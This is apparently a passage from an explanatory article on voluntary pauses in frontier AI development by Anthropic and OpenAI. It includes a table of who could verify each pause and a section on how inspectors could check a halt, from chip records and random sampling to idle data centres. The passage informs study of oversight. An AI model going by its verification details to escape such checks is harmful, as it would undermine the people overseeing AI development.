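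Anthropic then went further by itself, delaying *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models and barred each new model that advances the frontier from working on later models for 14 days, except on safety. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

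| Who and when | What stopped | For how long | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Nobody, on the public record |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Nobody, on the public record |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models | 11 days | METR and Redwood reviewed safeguards but had not verified the fixes |
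| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | METR staff inside the company |
| Anthropic, November | Use of new models to develop later ones | 14 days per model | METR staff inside the company |

Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, so they may be able to confirm the delay. Mowshowitz says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

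Goertzel had expected little from any of this. Two days after the September essay, he called the plan "precalculatedly abortive" and argued that sincere worry was thoroughly mixed with self-interest and elitism. He thinks people have competing motives and tell themselves flattering stories about which one drives them, so he doesn't think Amodei is simply lying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares.

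Some of the evidence supports them. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to be very costly. Amodei also wants tighter limits on the chips his Chinese competitors can buy.

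On the other hand, he is asking for legal limits that would bind Anthropic and exempt smaller companies, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Goertzel's prediction looks partly right so far. Companies have not slowed down together, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But the evaluators arrived, and Anthropic postponed a major training run. If self-interest is the problem, the remedy is for someone else to set the limits, which is what Karpf wants.

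These episodes show that companies can stop. OpenAI halted its most valuable training twice in two months and stayed in business, and it used the second pause to find flaws it might otherwise have missed. They provide much less evidence about an industry-wide or international pause. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, its rivals carried on, and no halt has yet lasted long enough for a large overhang to build. Nobody had to make an unwilling company or country comply, which is the hardest part of a general pause.

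### What would verification require?

A complete halt is the easiest limit to check. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could confirm that it was idle without learning any secrets.

Most proposals, however, would let companies keep running their existing models for customers. Inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training on the same chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips should regularly save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a secret training run used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

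1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Inspectors could verify a slowdown only if they knew where all the advanced chips were. Governments would have to track these chips from the factory onwards and account for the many that companies have already bought. They would also need to protect employees who report hidden projects.

Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to verify, because the chips would be doing permitted work and the new model might be running legally for safety research. An evaluator would have to read records of what staff and AI agents asked the model to do, then judge whether each task concerned safety. That requires the kind of access METR has been negotiating with Anthropic, and even METR had to publish its November findings without much of its best evidence. The Chinese government is unlikely to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company, or to let a similar group read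 the records of Chinese laboratories.

An agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably have to start with a cruder measure. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. Even a pause of a few weeks would test whether each country would admit the other's inspectors, which no company's pause has done.
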